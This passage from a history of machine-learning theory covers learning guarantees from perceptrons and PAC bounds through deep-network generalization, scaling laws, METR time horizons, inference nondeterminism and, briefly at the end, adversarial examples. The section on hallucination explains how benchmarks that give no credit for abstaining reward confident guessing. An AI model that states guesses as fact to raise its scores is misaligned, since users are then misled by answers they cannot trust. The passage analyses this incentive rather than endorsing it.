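The theorem also requires the data to be separable, meaning that a straight line can put every example on its proper side. Even a very simple rule can break this condition. Suppose a message is suspicious if it has an attachment or a link but not both. Let a and b be the weights for an attachment and a link, and c a constant added to every score. The attachment-only and link-only messages require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The messages with neither and with both require c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. No values of a, b and c satisfy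 both, so the perceptron keeps adjusting its weights forever.

Block and Levin (1970), in *On the boundedness of an iterative procedure*, proved that the weights still stay within a fixed range when this happens. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also describe a weaker limit on the mistakes. For any dividing line and any margin γ, each example on which the perceptron made a correction gets a penalty. The penalty is 0 if the example is at least γ from the line on the correct side, 1 if it is on the line, and 2 if it is γ away on the wrong side. If the penalties add up to L, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √L)² mistakes. With R/γ = 10 and L = 25, that is 225. But L usually keeps growing as more examples arrive, so this limit doesn't guarantee that the mistakes will eventually stop.

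### Noisy measurements

Gradient descent has a related difficulty when it uses one example at a time, because the slope of the loss differs from one example to the next. In the doubling task, the average slope is zero at the best weight, 1.94, but the slope there is −0.32 for the first example alone and 0.32 for the second. With a fixed step size, the weight will therefore never settle.

Two statisticians had already solved a more general version of this problem. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, supposed that an experimenter wants the level x at which some unknown quantity equals a target value, and can take only noisy readings. Their rule is

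next x = x + step size × (target − reading)

One of their applications is finding the dose at which, say, 90 per cent of subjects respond. Each trial tests one subject and gives a reading of 1 for a response or 0 for none. A response lowers the dose by 0.1 of a step, and a non-response raises it by 0.9. At the right dose there are on average nine responses for every non-response, so the movements cancel.

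If the step sizes shrink too quickly, the procedure can stop short of the answer, and if they shrink too slowly, noise keeps pushing it off course. Robbins and Monro required the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one, as is the case for 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They proved that the average squared distance from the right level falls to zero, provided that the readings stay within some limit and that the true quantity never falls as x rises and is rising at the right level.

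If the reading is the slope of the loss on one randomly chosen example and the target is zero, the Robbins-Monro procedure is stochastic gradient descent, the basis of most later training of neural networks. The doubling model meets the conditions on the true quantity, because the average slope of its loss rises steadily with the weight and is zero at only one weight. It does not meet the requirement that readings be bounded, because the slope on a single example keeps growing as the weight does. Robbins and Monro thought this requirement could be considerably weakened, but they did not prove it. They proved only that the procedure converges in the limit, and they said they did not claim it was efficient.

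### Larger networks without the guarantee

A second layer of units solves the perceptron's problem with the rule "a link or an attachment but not both". If a middle unit detects messages that have both, the final unit can assign weights of 1 to the link, 1 to the attachment and −2 to the middle unit, and call the message suspicious if the total exceeds a half. A person can set the weights by hand in a case this small. Larger tasks require a way to calculate how much each middle unit contributed to an error, because the examples specify only the final output.

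Backpropagation supplies this by working backwards from the error with the chain rule of calculus. Several people found versions of it, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. The smallest possible case has a middle value h = w × x and an output v × h. Suppose an input of 1 should give 2, and both weights start at 1.

1. Going forwards, h is 1 and the output is 1, so the error is −1 and the squared loss is 1.
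2. The slope for v is twice the error times h, which is −2.
3. The slope for w is twice the error times v times x, which is also −2.
4. With a step size of 0.1, both weights move to 1.2. The output becomes 1.44 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

Real networks apply a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to each middle value. Without it, two layers of multiplication would be equivalent to one. The calculation is otherwise the same for any number of layers, and finding the slope for every weight takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

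The convergence guarantee fails even in this tiny network. If both weights start at zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never moves, although the loss is 4 and better weights exist. Larger networks can also have valleys that are not the lowest. Rumelhart and his co-authors admitted that their procedure might not find the best weights, and reported that in their experience networks rarely got stuck at much worse ones. That observation has held up well, but it is not a proof like Novikoff's.

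### Probably approximately correct

Meanwhile, theorists had proved results that did not depend on how the training went. They asked how far to trust a rule that already fits the examples, rather than whether a procedure will find a good rule. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the central result in 1971, and *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, gave a computational version. The guarantee became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

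Suppose each message has twenty yes-or-no features, and that a message is spam if it has every feature on some unknown list. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰ possible lists, a little over a million. A simple learner starts with all twenty features on its list and removes any feature that a spam example lacks. The remaining list fits every example. How many examples does it take before a list that fits them can be trusted on new messages?

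Let H be the set of possible rules and |H| the number of rules in it. A rule counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε (epsilon) of messages.

1. A particular bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It gets m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
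4. To keep this below some small number δ (delta), it is enough that m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With |H| = 2²⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the logarithms are 13.86 and 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 examples are enough. With at least 99 per cent probability over the draw of the examples, any list that fits them all is wrong on at most 5 per cent of new messages. "Approximately correct" refers to the 5 per cent, and "probably" to the 1 per cent chance of an unlucky set of examples.

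The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the rules adds only fourteen examples. Turing made a related point in 1950, when he observed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of signals applied. Twenty yes-or-no signals can therefore pick out at most one rule from 2²⁰. Greater accuracy requires many more examples, and an ε of 0.025 would need 739.

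The proof does not depend on how the learner found its rule, so it covers gradient descent, hand-tuning and guesswork. But it assumes that the rule fits every example. If no rule does, a similar argument requires (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²) examples, here 3,833, and guarantees only that each rule's error on the examples is within five percentage points of its true error.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with infinite sets of rules, such as all the straight lines that might divide a plane. They counted the different ways in which the rules can label a given set of points. Straight lines can split three points (not in a row) in all eight possible ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen. The link-and-attachment rule is an example of a split they cannot make. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can split in every possible way, which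 is three for lines in a plane. It plays much the same role in their bound as ln|H| does here. For the very large networks of the 2010s, bounds of this kind were usually too weak to be informative.

### What "drawn like the examples" excludes

The first two steps of the proof assume that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the messages the rule will later be used on. Spammers break this assumption when they study the filter and change their wording. Selling a filter trained on one company's mail to another company also breaks it. The assumption fails again if the examples include 370 copies of the same newsletter, which amount to only one example.

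Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all messages. If 4 per cent of messages are in Welsh, a rule that gets every one of them wrong may still meet the 5 per cent limit.

The bound is also useful only when the list of possible rules is short. With twenty features there are 2²⁰ different messages, and a learner that considers every way of labelling them as spam or not has 2 to the power 2²⁰ possible rules. The formula then requires about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of different messages. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, describe this situation. With just three features, for example, there are eight possible messages. If the learner has seen five of them, the other three can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with what it has seen. Each unseen message is spam in four of these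 cases and ordinary in the other four, so every learner is right about the unseen messages half the time on average, even one that does the opposite of what the examples suggest.

The average counts every conceivable world equally, and most of those worlds have no pattern. People use learning where they have reason to expect patterns, so the theorems give no reason to expect it to fail in practice. They do show that the expectation of patterns must come from something other than the data.

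Some theorists consider this dependence a fatal defect. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, propose that a machine learns a true probability only if its estimate converges to the true value and it can formally derive that convergence from the axioms, the definitions and its observations. No finite set of observations implies that future data will resemble past data, so a PAC guarantee does not qualify. Kim and Kang call it circular, because the assumption about the data presupposes the structure that the learner is meant to discover. They show that both conditions can be met for the probability of a sentence in a finite ideal body of text, and suggest that this may help explain why language models work.

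They are right that convergence and a proof of convergence are different things, and that the assumption cannot be derived from the data. But the conclusion that nothing has been learned without such a proof seems too strong. Hoare's proofs also start from preconditions that the program cannot establish, and nobody calls them circular. Tom Mitchell's definition, which requires only measured improvement, fits the ordinary use of "learning" much better. An ideal finite text is also a rather special case, because a machine could in principle read it to the end, which is impossible with next year's mail.

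### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The older bounds are for sorting things into two classes, so they do not apply directly to a model that has learned to imitate text. They argue that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model gives every response a probability, so one can turn it into a classifier that calls a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|. If this classifier's error rate on the test is c, the rate at which the model itself produces errors satisfies

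error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures calibration and is unrelated to the δ in the PAC bound. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to the responses above the threshold and the share of the training text those responses account for.

This is because the classifier can go wrong in two ways. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|, so if it accepts some fraction of all the errors, the model produces errors at least that often. If it rejects valid responses, the model has put too little probability on them, and the missing probability must be elsewhere. Some of it may be a calibration gap, which δ covers, and some may be on other low-probability valid responses, which can hold at most |V|/|E| between them. The rest is on errors. If c is 0.1, errors outnumber valid responses a thousand to one and δ is 0.01, the model produces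 errors at least 18.9 per cent of the time.

For birthdays, c has to be large, because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. Kalai and his co-authors show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The argument uses a wartime estimate of Turing's, in which the share of observations seen only once indicates how likely the next one is to be new.

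A model can avoid falsehoods without contradicting the theorem. A program that looks up known birthdays and otherwise answers "I don't know" never states a false one, but it has a large δ because it no longer imitates the text. Later training could in principle move a model in that direction. Kalai and his co-authors argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this, since nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right scores 0.6 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. They propose that each question should include a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. With t at 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so the same guess would average −0.6 and the model would do better to abstain.

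The mathematics treats every response as either valid or not, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as a complete invention. Kalai and his co-authors list this among the limits of their framework. The inequality also applies only while the model is well calibrated, so the explanation for why falsehoods survive later training is an argument about incentives, plausible but not proved. In The Conversation in 2025, Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, objected to the remedy on commercial grounds. He argued that people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that working out how confident to be on every question would require much more computing. His objection does not affect the inequality.

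### What a test can establish

Bounding the failure rate of a finished model by testing it requires much weaker assumptions than bounding the failure rate of any model a learner might have picked. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n fresh random inputs. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which is 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure.

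This explains why a held-out test is worth the examples it uses. The spam learner needed 370 examples to reach an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, because it chose its list after seeing them, and a bad list among the million possible ones might have fitted them by luck. For one list fixed in advance, ln|H| is zero, and 93 examples without a mistake are enough for the same guarantee. If the programmer then changes the model and tests it on the same 93 messages, the choice of model depends on them, and the smaller number no longer applies.

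The rule also shows how poorly testing works for rare failures. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Strictly speaking, any change to the software during that time would restart the count.

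### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman thought his colleagues should rely far more on tests with data held back from fitting. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001) he described two cultures. Most statisticians, 98 per cent by his estimate, assumed that a simple random process had produced their data, fitted its parameters, and drew conclusions about nature from the fitted model. The others treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted the held-back data well. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant between two university posts, belonged to the second group.

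His main complaint was that the first group's conclusions were about the model and applied to nature only if the model closely resembled it, which the usual checks were too weak to establish. If an analyst wants the five best predictors out of thirty, there are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and often many of these fit the data almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which factors matter. Predictive accuracy at least gives a way to tell a bad model from a good one. Breiman reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients and found that random forests, his own method of combining many decision trees, cut the error in predicting who would die from about 17 per cent to about 12. The forest was much harder to interpret than the standard formula, but Breiman answered that one can still measure how much each variable matters to its predictions, and that information from a more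 accurate model deserves more trust.

The journal printed four replies. Bruce Hoadley, who had built credit-scoring systems in industry, was largely sympathetic, and Emanuel Parzen thought statistics had many more than two cultures. Bradley Efron said the paper looked, at both first and second glance, like a case for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He held that the purpose of science is to open black boxes, and he warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones when their inventors make the comparison.

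David Cox raised the most serious objection. He pointed out that many of the predictions people want are for conditions very different from those in which the data were collected, such as the future course of the human form of mad cow disease in Britain or the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. Analysts have no data from those conditions to test a model on, so such predictions have to rest on some understanding of the cause, however well the model did on its test set.

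## 2012 to 2026: what can and cannot be predicted about a deep network

Until about 2012, people who built image-recognition programs mostly chose by hand which features to measure, such as edges or patches of texture, and used training only to weigh them. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their networks had about 60 million parameters each, and they trained every layer on 1.2 million labelled photographs. When programs were allowed five guesses per test photograph, their networks together missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Other researchers soon switched to deep networks, which have many layers.

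In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, described a change from code that programmers write line by line to neural networks, whose code is the weights that training picks out. Trencseni (2025) writes in *Karpathy* that Tesla replaced hand-written vision rules with networks, and that Karpathy now talks of a "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model in English.

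Karpathy admitted that such software can "silently fail", for instance by adopting biases from a training set too large for anyone to examine. Boykis (2017) replied that the best way to understand software is to see how it is written and to have the source code, so that you can change it. She pointed out that Karpathy himself makes his students program gradient descent from scratch.

For someone who cannot read a network's program, knowing what networks can represent is little help in predicting its behaviour, because they can represent nearly any function. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can carry out a classical numerical algorithm to a chosen accuracy with roughly as many units as the algorithm has elementary steps. One of their examples is Newton–Raphson root finding, the method behind Turing's division.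 They conclude that the power to approximate is "a baseline rather than a differentiator". It is harder to predict which function training will find.

### Networks that fit meaningless labels

The bounds of the previous section give a reason to trust a model that fits its examples, provided that it came from a limited set of possible models. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether this could be why deep networks do well on new inputs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with one picked at random, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results for a network with 1,649,402 parameters:

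| Training labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network fitted all 50,000 random labels, and training took only a little longer than with true labels. Its accuracy on the test photographs was necessarily no better than chance. The networks also fitted images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from a thousand categories, even though its settings had not been adjusted for the task.

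The network generalised fairly well without two common precautions against overfitting. Training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs and penalising large weights together raised its test score on true labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

The older bounds are too loose to be useful here. If each of the 1,649,402 parameters takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power 52.8 million possible models. The previous section's formula for rules that need not fit every example then guarantees only that the true error is within about 1,900 percentage points of the training error.

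The two runs in the table used the same network, the same number of photographs and the same training procedure, so any limit calculated from those alone on the gap between training and test accuracy must be the same for both. The gap was 90 points with random labels, so a valid limit must be at least 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the run with true labels, where the gap was 14. A better measure of the size of the set of models would not change this. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what their network had.

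### Guarantees for the model that training found

Part of the explanation is that training favors some of the models that fit over others. Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, in which the inputs 1 and 2 should give the output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0) and (−95, 50). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) can only add multiples of the input (1, 2) to the weights, so it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues noted that this holds for all linear models, but nobody has an equally exact statement for deep networks.

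Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such preferences explain most of the puzzle and are not unique to neural networks. He gives the example of a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise.

Wilson points out that a decades-old theorem already covers such cases. The earlier argument gave every rule in the set an equal share of the permitted risk δ. Here the programmer divides δ unequally before seeing any data, so that model h gets the fraction P(h) and all the fractions add up to at most 1. The chance that a given model's error on n random examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ × P(h) and solving for ε gives

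true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The risks add up to at most δ however many models there are, so the size of the set no longer matters, but it does matter whether training ends at a model that received a large share in advance.

Shares can conveniently be assigned by file size, with a model that can be stored in C bits getting a share of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must hold about 166,000 bits, the amount of information in the labels. The formula then allows a gap of 107 points, which guarantees nothing, as it should when the labels are random. For a network trained on true labels, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points at 95 per cent confidence requires a file no larger than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, and the uncompressed network is 37,000 times that size.

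Researchers can sometimes guarantee a limit on a large network's error rate. One method is to train only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed rule computes all the weights. Wilson cites a 2022 guarantee, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters gets at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong.

Wilson explains "double descent" in a similar way. As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises as the model begins to fit noise, and then falls again once the model is more than large enough to fit every example. At the peak, hardly any parameter settings fit the data. Beyond it, many settings fit perfectly, and training finds the simple ones more easily as the model gets larger. The effect drew wide attention in 2019, but he traces it back to at least 1989.

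Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that explanations like this rely too much on the word "simple". The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a set of models, while the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single model. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model with good generalisation. That simplicity also depends on how the model is encoded, since a different code can make a short description long.

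Wilson's bound is not a counterexample, even though file size belongs to a single model. Its guarantee comes from dividing up the risk among the models beforehand, which works because few models can have short files under any one code. A strange code that gave short files to very complicated models would produce an equally valid theorem. The theorem therefore explains why a compressible model that fits its examples will do well on similar ones, but not why networks trained on real photographs are compressible under the codes people happen to use, which is most of what was puzzling.

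Sterkenburg and colleagues mention another limit. If a tenth of all labels are wrong in an unpredictable way, no model can match more than nine tenths of new labels. A model that fits every training example then has a gap of at least ten percentage points between its training and test accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its loss on that token is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on this loss for models with about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. If three bits per parameter are enough to store such a model, it takes up 0.15 bits per training token. For a typical model, the bound is about 1.8 above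 the training loss, which is about 2.

A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of 13.5 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 3.8 to 2.2 per cent. A random guess among 50,000 tokens would give it 0.002 per cent, so the guarantee is loose but still informative. Finzi and colleagues show that it gets tighter as models grow, because storing each parameter more coarsely degrades larger models less. However, the guarantee covers only a fresh draw of each next token after the same preceding text, not new documents or new kinds of question.

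*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead derives its guarantee by counting the internal features that a model uses. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the guaranteed loss is 13.6 bits per token. The measured loss is 6.4 bits, and guessing gives 18.0. This means the model gives the right token about 1 chance in 86, while the guarantee is only 1 in 12,000. With a smaller sample of text, the same method gave no useful guarantee for the older model GPT-2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such guarantees to training by reward.

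A model's accuracy can be measured without these bounds. Testing a finished model on the 10,000 held-out photographs of CIFAR-10 measures its error rate to within 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The bounds are meant to explain why models do well on such tests, which theorists still disagree about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the field "plural rather than unified by a single theorem". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more optimistic and expects a theory that describes how training proceeds and resembles mechanics in physics. Such a theory would rely on measurement and approximation, so it would not make trained models predictable in the way Hoare's programs are.

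### Loss as a power of compute

One regularity is already good enough for planning. Finzi and colleagues recount how researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the best loss a developer can reach falls as a power of the compute, the number of calculations spent on training:

loss ∝ compute^(−γ)

If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, a little over a million times as much.

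In 2022 a team at DeepMind gave a more detailed formula, now named after its model Chinchilla. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6ND. If only N increases, the D term soon dominates, and vice versa, so it is best to use additional compute to increase both. Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D should each grow as the square root of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10²⁴ operations is to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

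OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. The scaling laws behind such predictions are curves fitted to past training runs, and Finzi and colleagues say the reasons for the power law are "not yet well understood". The laws also describe only the average loss over a large body of text.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

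Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected tasks on which small language models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

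The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets 0.1 per cent of answers right. At 80 per cent per token it scores 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35, and at 99 per cent it scores 90. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. Schaeffer's team found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for partial progress.

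This explains many jumps well, but they still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and people who use the model care about the whole answer. The jumps also remain hard to predict. A developer would have to know beforehand which smooth quantity to track and how it will grow, and there is no such quantity for an ability that nobody has thought of testing. The reply does show that a jump need not come from an abrupt change inside the model.

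### Ability as the length of a task

A benchmark score of 80 per cent is also a poor guide to what a model can do at work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation METR, proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time the tasks took people. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of one half.

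The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Growth before 2024 was about threefold a year, according to the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* (2026). The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November 2026.

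A model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of that length, and it can also fail at shorter ones. If, for illustration, the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 6.75 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A program with a correctness proof does not become less likely to succeed as its tasks get longer.

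Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that readers overlook how much shorter the horizons at 80 per cent success are, and that the tasks are unlike real work. For instance, a program must be able to score them, which leaves little room for judgement. The estimates are also rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66, which is so wide partly because few tasks were long enough to test the best models.

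METR has since added tasks without checkable answers, and the results support part of Witkin's objection. Staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research assignments without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For assignments of four to eight hours the figure was 35 per cent. From these figures, agents appear to succeed half the time on ordinary research work lasting around two or three hours, far below 27 hours, although that length is rising quickly.

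### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can also have the same average score on a held-out test but behave differently. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification, because the training examples and the test together do not determine which model training will produce.

One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects b others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and a fraction g of infected people recover per day. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate b − g. An epidemic with b = 0.3 and g = 0.1 and one with b = 0.5 and g = 0.3 both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, including held-out data from the same weeks. But in the first, each infected person infects three others before recovering, and the epidemic eventually reaches 94 per cent of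 the population. In the second, each infects about 1.7 others, and the epidemic reaches 68 per cent.

D'Amour's team found the same with deep networks. They trained one image classifier many times, changing only the random choices, such as the starting weights. The resulting models scored almost alike on the standard test, but their scores differed much more on photographs with added blur or altered contrast. Models that detect eye disease in retinal scans likewise had similar scores on the usual test, and their scores differed more on scans from a type of camera missing from the training set.

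This does not contradict the theorems about held-out tests, which do not cover images from other cameras. In practice, two hospitals could approve different models with identical test reports, and only one of the models would work on the new camera. The remedy is to test each trained model under the conditions in which people will use it, which requires anticipating those conditions.

### The same model and prompt, different answers

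A trained model is a fixed function, but developers usually add a random draw to language models, so the same prompt can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The Thinking Machines blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a trial in which Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

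The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounded result, and this can change a language model's answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One processor core adding from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and does the same with each remaining 4, so it ends at 1000. If two cores share the work, the first adds 1000 and 4 and rounds to 1000, the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. Running a model involves a vast number of such sums. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference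 can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer.

A model's answer can vary with how busy the server is, which the user can't see. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits the sums among the cores. Many engineers blamed the variation on cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main reason, since the same multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave identical results to the last bit.

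The fix is to split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix is slower because some cores sit idle. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach.

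This variation comes from how people run the model, not from anything it learned. When a model learns from rewards on its own answers, small arithmetic differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that adjusts the weights can also make the reward collapse partway through training. Thinking Machines avoided this by making the two programs' results match to the last bit.

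Spreadsheet users met a similar problem in August 2025, when Microsoft began testing a COPILOT function in Excel that let a cell send a plain-English request to a language model and display the reply. Microsoft recommended it for summarising text, sorting comments by sentiment and making up sample data. The company advised against using the function for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility", and warned against using it in financial reports and legal documents. It pointed users to ordinary formulas such as SUM for arithmetic and XLOOKUP for finding values in a workbook.

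The division is roughly between tasks with an exact specification, such as adding up a column, and tasks without one, such as deciding whether a customer's comment is a complaint. Microsoft added that the function was "non-deterministic" and that its results might change on recalculation or when the company replaced the underlying model. Making the arithmetic repeatable would not have prevented changes caused by a new model.

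Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT() function on 14 September 2026, while it was still in preview. It gave no technical reason, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, which suggests that the reasons may have been cost and the risk of lawsuits over wrong answers. The replacement is a chat pane beside the spreadsheet, so a person now reads the answer before it goes into a cell.

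## 2017 to 2026: attempts to prove properties of trained networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. The network classified one altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

An attacker can find adversarial examples with the same calculation used to train the network, but changes the photograph to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it.

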